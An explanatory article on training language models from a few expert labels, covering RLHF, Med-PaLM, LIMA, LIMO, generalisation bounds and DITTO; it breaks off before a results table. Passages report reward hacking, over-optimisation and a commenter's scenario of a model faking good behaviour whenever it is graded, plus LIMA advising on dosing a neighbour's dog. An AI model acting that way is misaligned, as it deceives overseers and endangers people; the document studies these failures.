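# Training AI systems on a few expert-labelled examples: does it generalise?

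## What does it mean to train an AI system on a few expert labels?

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word over a large body of text. Afterwards, people indicate which outputs are good, and further training makes similar outputs more likely. Most of this human feedback comes in bulk from paid workers. Some developers instead ask a handful of qualified people for a small number of careful judgements, and rely on the system to apply them to cases that nobody judged. This approach depends on generalisation, which is how well something learned from one set of cases holds on others.

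An expert label is any judgement by a qualified person that developers use to train or test a system. Suppose a physician spends about two days grading 100 of a model's answers to patients' questions, at ten minutes an answer. The model may then answer thousands of questions a week. The physician will read none of those answers, so her 100 grades have to stand in for the grades she would have given them.

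Google researchers ran a similar experiment. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, started with Flan-PaLM, a large model that already followed instructions but whose answers to the public's health questions disappointed clinicians. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), five clinicians wrote exemplary answers to a random sample of such questions, discarded those they felt they could not answer ideally, and kept 40. Training on those 40 adjusted only a short string of numbers placed before every prompt and left the model's own weights unchanged. The team called the result Med-PaLM.

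A separate panel of nine clinicians then rated answers to 140 questions from outside the training set, without knowing who or what had written them. They judged 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers to be in line with scientific consensus, against 92.6% of Med-PaLM's and 92.9% of those by clinicians. The share they thought potentially harmful fell from 29.7% for Flan-PaLM to 5.9% for Med-PaLM, so both measures improved a lot with only 40 examples. But in the preprint's figures, the share of answers with inappropriate or incorrect content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, against 1.4% for the clinicians. The team guessed that the examples had taught the model to write longer answers, which omit less but leave more room for mistakes. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the rise of under three points may well be noise, but the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is too large for that.

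### From labels to a trained model

Med-PaLM's clinicians wrote answers for the model to imitate. A physician who grades answers instead judges text the model has already written, and the standard way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), as canonical.

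The method starts from a pretrained model, which is a poor assistant on its own. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a raw model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Labellers therefore begin by writing demonstrations, which are examples of the desired output. Developers then fine-tune the model on these demonstrations, which means they continue its training on this smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is now a policy, a model that developers train to produce outputs.

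Next the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and labellers rank them. On these rankings the developers train a reward model, a version of the language model whose final layer gives a single number, r, in place of the next word. The number should be high for answers that the labellers would like. But labellers have given only preferences and no numbers, so something has to connect the two. That is the Bradley–Terry model:

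P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same probability as e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), which makes it easier to see that each answer's share is proportional to its exponentiated score. Suppose answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the reward model predicts that the physician will prefer a 73% of the time. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

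Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the physician preferred a, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If she preferred b, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the gradient on the two scores is nearly three times as large. Surprising labels therefore change the reward model most. One accidental wrong label might matter among 100 comparisons, though it would hardly matter among a million.

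The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the result, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. OpenAI's team set the zero point by convention, so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The core of what the algorithm maximises is

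r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that it gave before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its strength. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all. Every judgement came from the reward model, so the labellers' preferences had an influence on those prompts only as far as the reward model had generalised.

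A model trained with rewards also learns the errors in those rewards. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) trained two identical copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same clinical benchmark. One copy was rewarded for matching the benchmark's original answers, the other for matching recomputed answers. On 50 cases labelled by physicians, the first copy averaged 38.4% late in training and the second 51.9%. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the published margins of error, about 1.5 points, almost certainly leave out the uncertainty from testing on only 50 cases, which is roughly 14 points either way for each model on its own.

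RLHF is now only one part of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Lambert also lists fine-tuning on demonstrations and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each output, for instance against a known answer. When a program can do this, experts don't need to grade every output, although someone still has to make sure the known answers are correct. Expert labels matter most when no program can check the output, as with advice to a worried patient or a plan for a research project.

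### What an expert label looks like

Experts can express a judgement in several forms. The labels below are invented, but the question they relate to, "How do you know if ear pain is serious?", comes from the Med-PaLM study.

| Form | What the physician might supply |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | "Most earaches have a minor cause. See a doctor if the pain is severe, lasts more than a few days, or comes with dizziness or weakness in the face." |
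| Comparison | Answer A, which opens with the warning signs, is better than answer B, which only lists causes. |
| Score | 4 out of 7 |
| Written feedback | "The causes are right, but the answer mentions brain tumours without saying how rare they are, and the advice on when to see a doctor comes last." |
| Rubric | Names at least two warning signs (+5). States when to see a doctor (+3). Names a frightening cause without saying how rare it is (−4). |

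In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) accept as demonstrations examples that a person writes from scratch, the person's edits to a model's draft, or outputs that the person liked in the past.

Experts can compare two answers on several criteria instead of giving a single verdict. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test set for medical reward models, three general practitioners picked the better of two answers separately for accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. A single verdict would not show that one answer was more accurate but less comprehensive than the other.

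Scores hold more information than comparisons, since a 5 against a 2 is a clearer win than a 5 against a 4. According to Lambert, developers usually keep only which answer scored higher and use that in the Bradley–Terry loss. Meta's Llama 2 team kept the gap by subtracting it inside the formula, −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m), where m would be 3 for scores of 5 and 2. The reward model then had to separate the two answers by more before its loss became small. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing its benefit shrink at larger scale.

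A rubric puts the expert's judgement into the grading criteria instead of into verdicts on individual answers. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which describes a medical model, attached a fixed rubric to each open-ended training question and used a small language model to grade answers against it. To check the grader, doctors gave their own verdicts on 200 combinations of question, answer and criterion. The small model's verdicts matched the doctors' reasonably well, and those of GPT-4.1, which was used for the final evaluation, matched better. The developers also checked the rubrics against the source case reports and discarded 11.6% of the rubric items as a result.

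### How few is few?

There is no agreed number of labels that counts as "a few". At the low end, Shaikh and colleagues work with fewer than ten demonstrations from one person, for tasks such as writing emails in that person's style. They say that fine-tuning usually requires around 1,000 samples, and RLHF thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Med-PaLM's 40 answers are also few by that standard.

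At the high end, "few" can mean thousands of labels. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a model to write short stories using about 3,000 graded outputs, compared with on the order of 100,000 for direct training on the expert's grades. With the smaller number, and using rubrics to convey the expert's views, they recovered up to 35% of the improvement from direct training. Their "expert" was a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote a long critique of each story and then gave a score. A human expert who spent ten minutes on each of 3,000 stories would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

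Ordinary data collection is larger still. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who supplied demonstrations for most of about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to another 33,000, with four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there must have been between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These totals slightly overstate how much information the dataset holds, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern) in a single pass through the data.

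Researchers have also used small expert sets to guide bulk collection. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF study, the researchers made about 100 comparisons themselves and used them, with written instructions, to explain the task to workers at the labelling company Scale AI, whose labels then trained the model. The researchers recognised that if the same workforce also evaluates the finished model, a good result shows that the model fits the workers' judgements but does not show that those judgements capture what the researchers cared about.

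### Cases that nobody labelled

Suppose the 100 answers the physician graded were all about common complaints, such as earache or a cough, and all came from an early version of the model. The claim that her grades "generalise" could then mean quite different things, depending on which unlabelled cases it refers to.

Generalising might mean handling a new case of the same kind, such as another patient with a cough. Most of the reassuring evidence is about this kind of generalisation. Med-PaLM's 140 test questions came from the same three collections as its training examples, and Ye and Benton tested on 150 story prompts from the same source as the 500 they trained on. OpenAI's team went slightly further by testing on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and by hiring a second group of labellers to see whether the model suited people other than those who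 had trained it.

It is harder to generalise to a different kind of case, such as a question about a drug dose for a small child or a question written in Portuguese. Such a difference between the labelled cases and the cases in use is called a distribution shift. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, describe agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. When researchers moved the coin for the test, the agents often ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. The survey calls this goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even when the reward in training was faultless. Training on the physician's grades could go wrong in the same way. If every good answer among her 100 happened to end with advice to see a doctor, the grades would not show whether she valued that advice in itself or only where it was warranted.

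Training also changes the outputs that the reward model has to score. Even on one of the 100 questions the physician dealt with, the policy's answers may resemble nothing she graded, because hundreds of training steps have moved it towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Ji and colleagues use the term reward hacking for an agent that does well by the stand-in measure but badly by human standards. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the expert's own opinion of the outputs falls. Ye and Benton saw this within a few hundred steps of training against an uncorrected reward model. Testing the reward model on held-back answers won't reveal the problem if an earlier version of the policy wrote them.

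Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking can produce bad answers that look the same, and Ji and colleagues grant that the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. A rough test is to check the reward model's score for the bad answer. If the score is high, the reward model is wrong, and new expert labels on similar answers should help. If the score is low, the reward model is correct, but the policy failed to generalise from its training.

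### Two meanings of "elicitation"

Researchers use the word elicitation for two unrelated activities. One is expert elicitation, the procedure for getting judgements from experts, which includes deciding whom to ask, what to show them and how to word the question. Singhal and colleagues had three clinicians independently rate 25 answers from each dataset, then revised the instructions until the ratings converged before starting the main evaluation.

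Capability elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has from pretraining. Lambert compares a pretrained model to a Formula 1 chassis, from which a good team gets far more speed over a season without replacing it. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers changed the post-training and left most of the pretraining the same. Flan-PaLM is consistent with this, since it correctly answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam before it was trained on any of the clinicians' 40 answers.

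If a model still gives poor advice about earache after training on the physician's 100 grades, it may lack the medical knowledge, which better grading will not supply. Or the grading form may not have included a question about the problem with the advice.

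## Why might a few examples be enough?

Pretraining exposes a model to far more medical information than any physician could convey in 100 grades. The text includes both good and bad advice, so the model can probably already answer like a careful doctor, a frightened forum poster or a vitamin advertisement. If so, the physician's labels only have to indicate which of these ways of answering she wants, and that takes much less information than teaching the model medicine.

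Suppose there were 1,024 equally plausible ways of answering, and each label ruled out half of those that remained. Ten labels would leave only one, because 2^10 = 1,024. Real labels are less efficient. For example, nearly every plausible way of answering avoids telling a patient to pour bleach into the ear, so a low grade for that advice rules out almost none of them. Several ways of answering may also fit all 100 labels, some of them by luck. Learning theory puts a limit on how wrong one that fits is likely to be.

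### The Occam bound

Call any fixed way of assigning labels to cases a rule, and write h for it. Before looking at any labels, give every rule a weight P(h), its prior, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Then collect n labels on cases drawn independently from some source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that agrees with all n labels satisfies

error ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

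The error is the share of new cases from the same source that the rule gets wrong, and δ is the accepted risk that the labelled sample was misleading. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) credits the bound to David McAllester, who introduced it in the late 1990s. The bound is lower for simple rules whenever the prior gives them more weight.

The proof starts with a rule that is wrong on a share ε of cases. It gets one random label right with probability 1 − ε, and all n of them with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The proof then allows each rule h its own share of the risk, P(h)δ. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) uses the same step for a more general version. Setting e^(−εn) equal to P(h)δ and solving for ε gives the right-hand side of the bound. A rule with a larger error than that has a chance of at most P(h)δ of fitting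 every label by luck, and these chances add up to at most δ over all the rules.

For the physician's 100 grades and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, and the bound depends on the prior as follows.

| Prior weight of the rule | ln(1/P(h)) | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2^100 | 69.3 | 72.3% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 6.93 | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 5.3% |
| 1 (no other rule in play) | 0 | 3.0% |

Pretraining affects the bound through the prior. If it raises the weight of the right rule from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 10, the bound falls from 9.9% to 5.3% with no new labels. With the old prior, the physician would have had to grade about 187 answers to get the same bound. No prior can lower the bound below 3.0%, though, because a rule that is wrong on 3% of cases still has about a 5% chance of matching all 100 labels.

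These figures rest on strong assumptions. The cases in use must come from the same source as the labelled ones, so the bound has nothing to offer on children's drug doses if all 100 answers were about adults with coughs. The rule must also fit every label. For rules that make some mistakes, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a weaker version:

error ≤ (share of labels the rule gets wrong) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

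If a rule with a prior of 0.1 disagrees with 5 of the 100 grades, the bound on its error is 5% + 16.3% = 21.3%. The physician would need about 940 labels to reduce the 16.3 points to 5.3. The earlier figures therefore look good largely because they assume a perfect fit, which is unlikely if she would grade some of the answers differently on another day.

A poor choice of prior is less of a problem because, as Wilson points out, the bound holds for any prior, and a bad one only makes it loose. But the prior must not depend on the labels. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used a language model as the prior, so a prompt counted as probable if the model assigned its wording a high probability. The prompts were for an image classifier, and the team had to assume that nobody had trained its image encoder on the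 same labelled images. Developers who train on much of the public web can't easily rule out such overlap.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the same idea with only 150–300 labelled examples. Each candidate rule was a prompt asking Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether an online comment was hate speech. They improved the prior by first giving the model a sentence explaining what the prompt was for. This made the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" about 300,000 times more probable. A simpler prompt, "Is this hate speech?", had the tightest bound, which guaranteed an error of no more than 46.8%. That prompt's measured error on test comments was 11.2%.

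So the guarantee allowed four times as many mistakes as the prompt made, and was barely better than a coin toss. The best prompt the team found without the explanatory sentence had a worse bound, 88.2%. When they let the search optimise for accuracy alone, it produced a long prompt that made the fewest training mistakes but had a bound of 163%, which guarantees nothing. That prompt did slightly worse than the short one on the test comments, but the difference was within the margin of error. The theory gives a reason why prior knowledge reduces the need for labels, but the systems generalise much better than it can guarantee, so the case for small label sets has to rest mainly on experiments.

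### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known experiment is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for "less is more for alignment". Alignment here means training a model to behave as its users want. *LIMA* fine-tuned LLaMa, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning.

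"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

Few of the 1,000 examples were expert labels of the kind a physician would give. The team picked 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from Reddit. They wrote another 200 answers themselves and took 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied questions and a uniform style of answer. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were too short, too long or in the first person. They also required a score of at least 10, which is based on users' votes, so thousands of strangers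 had already done some of the grading.

Paid workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with answers from the leading products of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMa that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by another model.

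The study's conversation tests give more direct evidence on whether the labels were selecting a behaviour or teaching one. None of the 1,000 examples was a multi-turn conversation, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. The team then added 30 example dialogues and trained a new version, which failed on 1 of 46 turns. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, so this supports the hypothesis, though the test covered only ten conversations.

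In experiments with a smaller LLaMa model, increasing the training set up to 16-fold did not improve the scores ChatGPT gave the model's answers. Filtering 2,000 examples for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied questions also helped, although the comparison was between Stack Exchange and wikiHow, which differ in more than variety.

The human evaluation's headline figures overstate LIMA's performance because they count ties in its favour. The 46% against Claude combines the 24% of cases where workers preferred LIMA with the 22% where they saw no significant difference. Excluding ties, LIMA won 31% of the time. The team reported no results on standard benchmarks, which would have allowed comparison with other models, and wrote most of the test prompts themselves. Separate groups of authors wrote the training and test prompts, but the team acknowledges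 that the groups had been in close contact beforehand.

People's preferences may be a better guide than benchmarks, whose questions can leak into pretraining data, and GPT-4 was about the strongest model LIMA could have been compared with. These points defend only the study's claim about average quality, and a model that usually writes pleasant answers can still occasionally write a dangerous one. The 1,000 examples included 13 in which the answer partly or fully refused a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. One user wanted to slip something that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA replied with advice on dosing an antihistamine. The other products answered the same prompts, but the team reported no safety figures for them, so it is hard to tell whether 80% was good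 for its time, though it is clearly too low for a medical adviser.

LIMA made a good case that 1,000 examples can teach a pretrained model to respond in the manner of an assistant. It did not settle whether so few examples can also make a model reliable, or prepare it for tasks that depend on more than manner.

### Reasoning from 817 examples

Mathematics is a harder test because a model can't score better just by sounding confident. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 817 problems with worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The 6.5% starting point for AIME in the paper's abstract is the same model's score after training on 100,000 examples from another dataset, which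 had made it worse.

A fairer comparison is with a set of 114,000 examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Training on those gave 50.2% on AIME, against 57.1% for LIMO. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems, and it's safer to conclude that LIMO's 817 examples did about as well as the 114,000 than that they did better. LIMO's gains also carried over to recent Chinese exam papers, though its training set contained no Chinese.

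Ye and colleagues explain the result much as the LIMA team did. They argue that the model had learned the mathematics in pretraining and needed only examples of how to use it, in the form of long solutions that include checks of their steps. To test this, they trained an older model of the same size and architecture, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500. Since the examples were identical, the difference must come from the models' earlier training. The newer model was pretrained on better data, particularly in mathematics and code, but its post-training was also newer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

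The quality of the solutions also mattered. For 500 of the problems, the team sorted solutions into five levels by how well they were organised, explained and checked. Training on the best level instead of the worst raised scores by about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500.

LIMO used 817 training examples, but it is weaker evidence for small sets of human labels than that number suggests, because producing the examples took a great deal of computation and earlier training. LIMO started from tens of millions of problems and used several models to discard the ones that were too easy. Models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote many of the solutions, and a program could check the final answers. A physician who grades 100 answers about earache has no such pool to choose from, and usually no known answer to check against.

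### How much does adaptation add?

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have mostly objected that a few examples don't get a model to its best performance. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off quickly as developers add training data, but on many tasks performance kept improving.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) give a testable definition of superficial knowledge as whatever a model gains when training adjusts only its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of word. Training that layer alone was enough to make a pretrained model's answers safe and non-toxic. However, the model still scored below the fully trained one on grade-school arithmetic and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.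 The physician's preferences on tone may therefore be easier to convey than her preferences on content.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the output layer is an arbitrary place to look, and propose measuring adaptation by the length of a program. Given a model's weights, the complexity of a task at some level of performance is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes the model reach that level. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed. No procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so any program that works gives only an upper limit on the task's complexity.

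The limits they found are low. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. On a smaller model, adjusting only the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

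This makes the hypothesis more precise and more modest. The claim is now that short programs with access to a pretrained model can reach high performance on many complex tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to define "short" or "high", so no single result could refute it. They also concede that the last few points of accuracy may require far more information, which is most of what the critics had claimed.

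A short program can also take many labels to find. The team measured only the finished program, not the data and search used to find it. Under the Occam bound, a 4,358-bit program has a prior weight of about 2^(−4,358), so guaranteeing an error below 10% would take about 30,000 labels, even if the program got every one of them right. The bound is pessimistic, as the hate-speech prompts showed, and a good prompt may contain only a few examples. Still, the program's half a kilobyte is tiny compared with terabytes of pretraining text but large compared with 100 comparisons, which carry at most 100 bits in total. Demonstrations carry far more information. LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations contained about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

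How much information a model needs also depends on its earlier training. After pretraining alone, the small model SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until the programs reached about 6 gigabytes. After ordinary post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because the post-training had included GSM8K's training data. But the pattern fits the other successes with small sets, since LIMO and Med-PaLM (with its 40 answers) both started from models that already followed instructions. Developers with only a few expert labels would do well to apply them last, to a model that others have already trained on many cheaper ones.

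### Will the need for labels shrink or grow?

*How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, a forum post online by December 2022, asks whether these savings will continue as models improve. According to the post, the answer changes what developers should prepare for. They could scrutinise every label in a small dataset, and perhaps even consult the public on it. A large dataset would force them to delegate the labelling, so they would have to train labellers, check their work and guard against deliberate errors.

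Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, especially after pretraining. Developers may need very good data only for the last few rounds of training. Models could also do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people. In the extreme case, a model could learn everything about how people evaluate its outputs from unlabelled text, and it would then need only a few labels to learn that this evaluation is its objective. The post's author adds that the instruction to do what people intend contains very little information once a model can understand it.

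That last step is the selection argument in its purest form. In terms of the Occam bound, it assumes that "do what the physician intends" is a single rule with a large prior weight, and that the model would infer the details without being given them.

On the other hand, reinforcement learning can be very wasteful with data, because a reward conveys so little about what was right or wrong. Systems that learn simple video games from scratch may need tens or hundreds of millions of samples. For models trained from scratch, there is also a limit to how far a larger model can reduce the amount of data needed, since the usual formulas for predicting performance contain separate terms for model size and amount of data. Those formulas don't apply to pretrained models, but these must also need some minimum amount of data. Teaching a model in detail how people evaluate it could make it better at exploiting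 the evaluation. Developers will also want more capable models to do harder and more specialised work, which may take more information to specify.

LIMA and LIMO appeared after the post and strengthen the first side, but only for an assistant's manner and for mathematics with checkable answers. They have little bearing on the point about specialised work. One commenter on *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* makes a suggestive comparison with Google, which has thousands of people rate its search results and trains them with a 200-page handbook. These raters presumably already have a good idea of what a useful search result is, and "give people what they are looking for" would fit on one line, but Google evidently found that the details needed the rest of the handbook.

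Another commenter thinks developers should aim for less than a few hundred hours of human feedback. The physician's 100 grades take about 17 hours, well within that target. The post's author shares the intuition that little feedback may be needed, but notes that RLHF projects at the time used thousands of hours. The author also expects that developers could afford to spend well over 1% of their training costs on alignment if they had to.

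### Two rules, the same labels

Another comment on the post raises a problem that a larger budget may not solve. Many different policies, some good and some bad, can achieve any given level of success on a set of training data, so fitting the labels doesn't determine what a model does elsewhere.

Suppose the physician gives high grades to answers that send only the patients with a warning sign to a doctor. In her 100 cases, every patient with a warning sign also happens to report severe pain, and no other patient does. All her grades then fit both a rule of referring patients with a warning sign and a rule of referring patients who report severe pain.

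| Case | Rule A: refer if there is a warning sign | Rule B: refer if the pain is severe |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled: severe earache, weakness in the face | Refer | Refer |
| Labelled: mild earache after a cold | Don't refer | Don't refer |
| Not labelled: weakness in the face, no pain | Refer | Don't refer |

The Occam bound limits a rule's error as long as new patients come from the same source as the examples. If each rule had a prior of 0.1, each has an error of at most 5.3%, so if the physician meant A, B is wrong about no more than roughly one patient in 19. B could be wrong about nearly all patients from another source, such as a clinic for facial weakness, without violating the bound.

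More labels of the same kind can't distinguish rule A from rule B. By Bayes' theorem, each rule's probability after labelling is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the labels under that rule. Both rules fit the labels perfectly, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If A was three times as probable as B before the physician started, it is still three times as probable after 100,000 such labels. A single label on the patient with no pain would distinguish them, but someone would have to think to ask for it.

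When several rules fit the same examples, something other than the examples determines which one the model learns. Wilson illustrates this with curves. If some data points lie on a straight line, a very flexible formula can pass through all of them in countless ways, most of which swing wildly between the points. With a penalty on the more complicated terms, the fitted curve is the straight line, although the formula could still produce the other curves. He argues that large neural networks generalise because they have a similar mild bias towards simple solutions.

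Pretraining presumably adds other preferences. Medical text links facial weakness with seeing a doctor whether or not there is pain, which should favour Rule A. This is the best answer to the commenter's objection, and a reasonable one for earaches. But it depends on the model favouring the same rule as the physician, and her 100 grades provide no evidence that it does. Simplicity alone could favour the wrong rule, since "is the pain severe?" is a simpler question than "is there any warning sign?".

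A commenter on the post raises a more worrying case. If a model understands what people intend before anyone has trained it to act on that understanding, the commenter argues, it may already have some other goal, and could use its understanding to fake good behaviour during training. The two rules would then be "give the advice the physician would endorse" and "give the advice she would endorse whenever she is grading". They agree on every answer she will ever grade, so no case she labels can tell them apart, as the patient without pain could. The commenter suggests rewarding good behaviour early, before the model can fake it, but grants that training at that stage can't select for a deep understanding of what people want.

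## How is a handful of examples turned into a training signal?

Suppose the physician writes seven good answers herself instead of grading 100 of the model's. The simplest way to use them is ordinary fine-tuning, which worked well for LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations. But a model can memorise seven answers in a few passes, and more passes teach it little about what she would tell the next patient. To avoid this problem, developers can generate many comparisons from each demonstration, or train a reward model mostly on other data and use her labels to fit only a small part of it.

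### DITTO

Shaikh and colleagues generate the comparisons with a method they call DITTO, short for Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization. It assumes that an expert's answer is better than whatever the model would have written for the same prompt. If so, every answer the model writes can be the losing side of a comparison, and nobody has to read it. With seven demonstrations, the procedure goes like this:

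1. Fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, but stop before it has memorised them.
2. Have the model write 10 answers to each of the seven prompts.
3. Pair each demonstration with the 10 answers to its prompt. This gives 7 × 10 = 70 comparisons, and the demonstration wins all of them.
4. Train the model on these comparisons for 10 updates, then go back to step 2 with the updated model.

Shaikh and colleagues ran DITTO for four rounds. From the second round on, it also reuses answers from earlier rounds, pairing them with the demonstrations and ranking answers from later versions of the model above those from earlier versions. After two rounds, there are 140 possible comparisons that rank a demonstration above an answer, and 7 × 10 × 10 = 700 that rank a newer answer above an older one. In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with a current answer, 20% pair a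 demonstration with an older answer, and 10% pair a newer answer with an older one.

All these comparisons come from the same seven texts, so they add no information about what the physician wants beyond the assumed ranking. The ranking only has to hold on average. Its weaker part is the assumption that later versions are better. Shaikh and colleagues found that models tended to improve from round to round, but performance dipped by 3.4% in the second round before rising again.

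For step 4, DITTO uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, has an exact solution. The best policy takes the probability that the starting model gave to each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

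where c(x) depends only on the prompt. A comparison subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. For a demonstration d and a model's answer s, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(d|x) / π₀(d|x)] − β ln [π(s|x) / π₀(s|x)])

In DITTO, π₀ is the model after the brief fine-tuning in step 1, and β is 0.05. When training starts, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If training then raises the demonstration's log-probability by 20 and lowers that of the model's answer by 20, the difference in scores becomes 0.05 × 40 = 2 and the loss falls to −ln σ(2) = 0.13. Spread over an email of 200 tokens, a change of 20 in log-probability changes each token's probability by only about 10%.

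Fine-tuning only makes the demonstrations more probable. DPO can also make the model's own answers less probable, so it can remove a habit that the expert doesn't share.

Shaikh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, DITTO can do better than the demonstrations when judged by the expert's own standard. These require the trained policy to be close enough to the best possible one, which nobody can check without knowing how the expert would score every answer. DITTO's derivation defines the expert as someone whose answers earn the highest possible reward on average, so no policy can beat that average. The result is therefore useful only when the demonstrations fall short of what the expert would ideally want, perhaps because she wrote them in a hurry.

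### Results on writing style

In the larger of two tests, Shaikh and colleagues used seven texts from each of 20 authors. Ten were students who wrote emails and blog posts, and ten wrote news articles. The team trained a separate model for each author, starting from Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model that already follows instructions. GPT-4 compared outputs from two methods with a real text by the author and picked the output that matched it more closely.

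In the smaller test, sixteen people each chose four email-writing tasks and wrote two demonstrations for two of them, usually by editing a draft from GPT-4. They then compared outputs for the other two tasks without knowing which method had produced them. They could also write and refine their own prompt for GPT-4. Many were PhD students who already knew how to prompt a model.

The win rates below are the share of its comparisons with the other methods that each method won.

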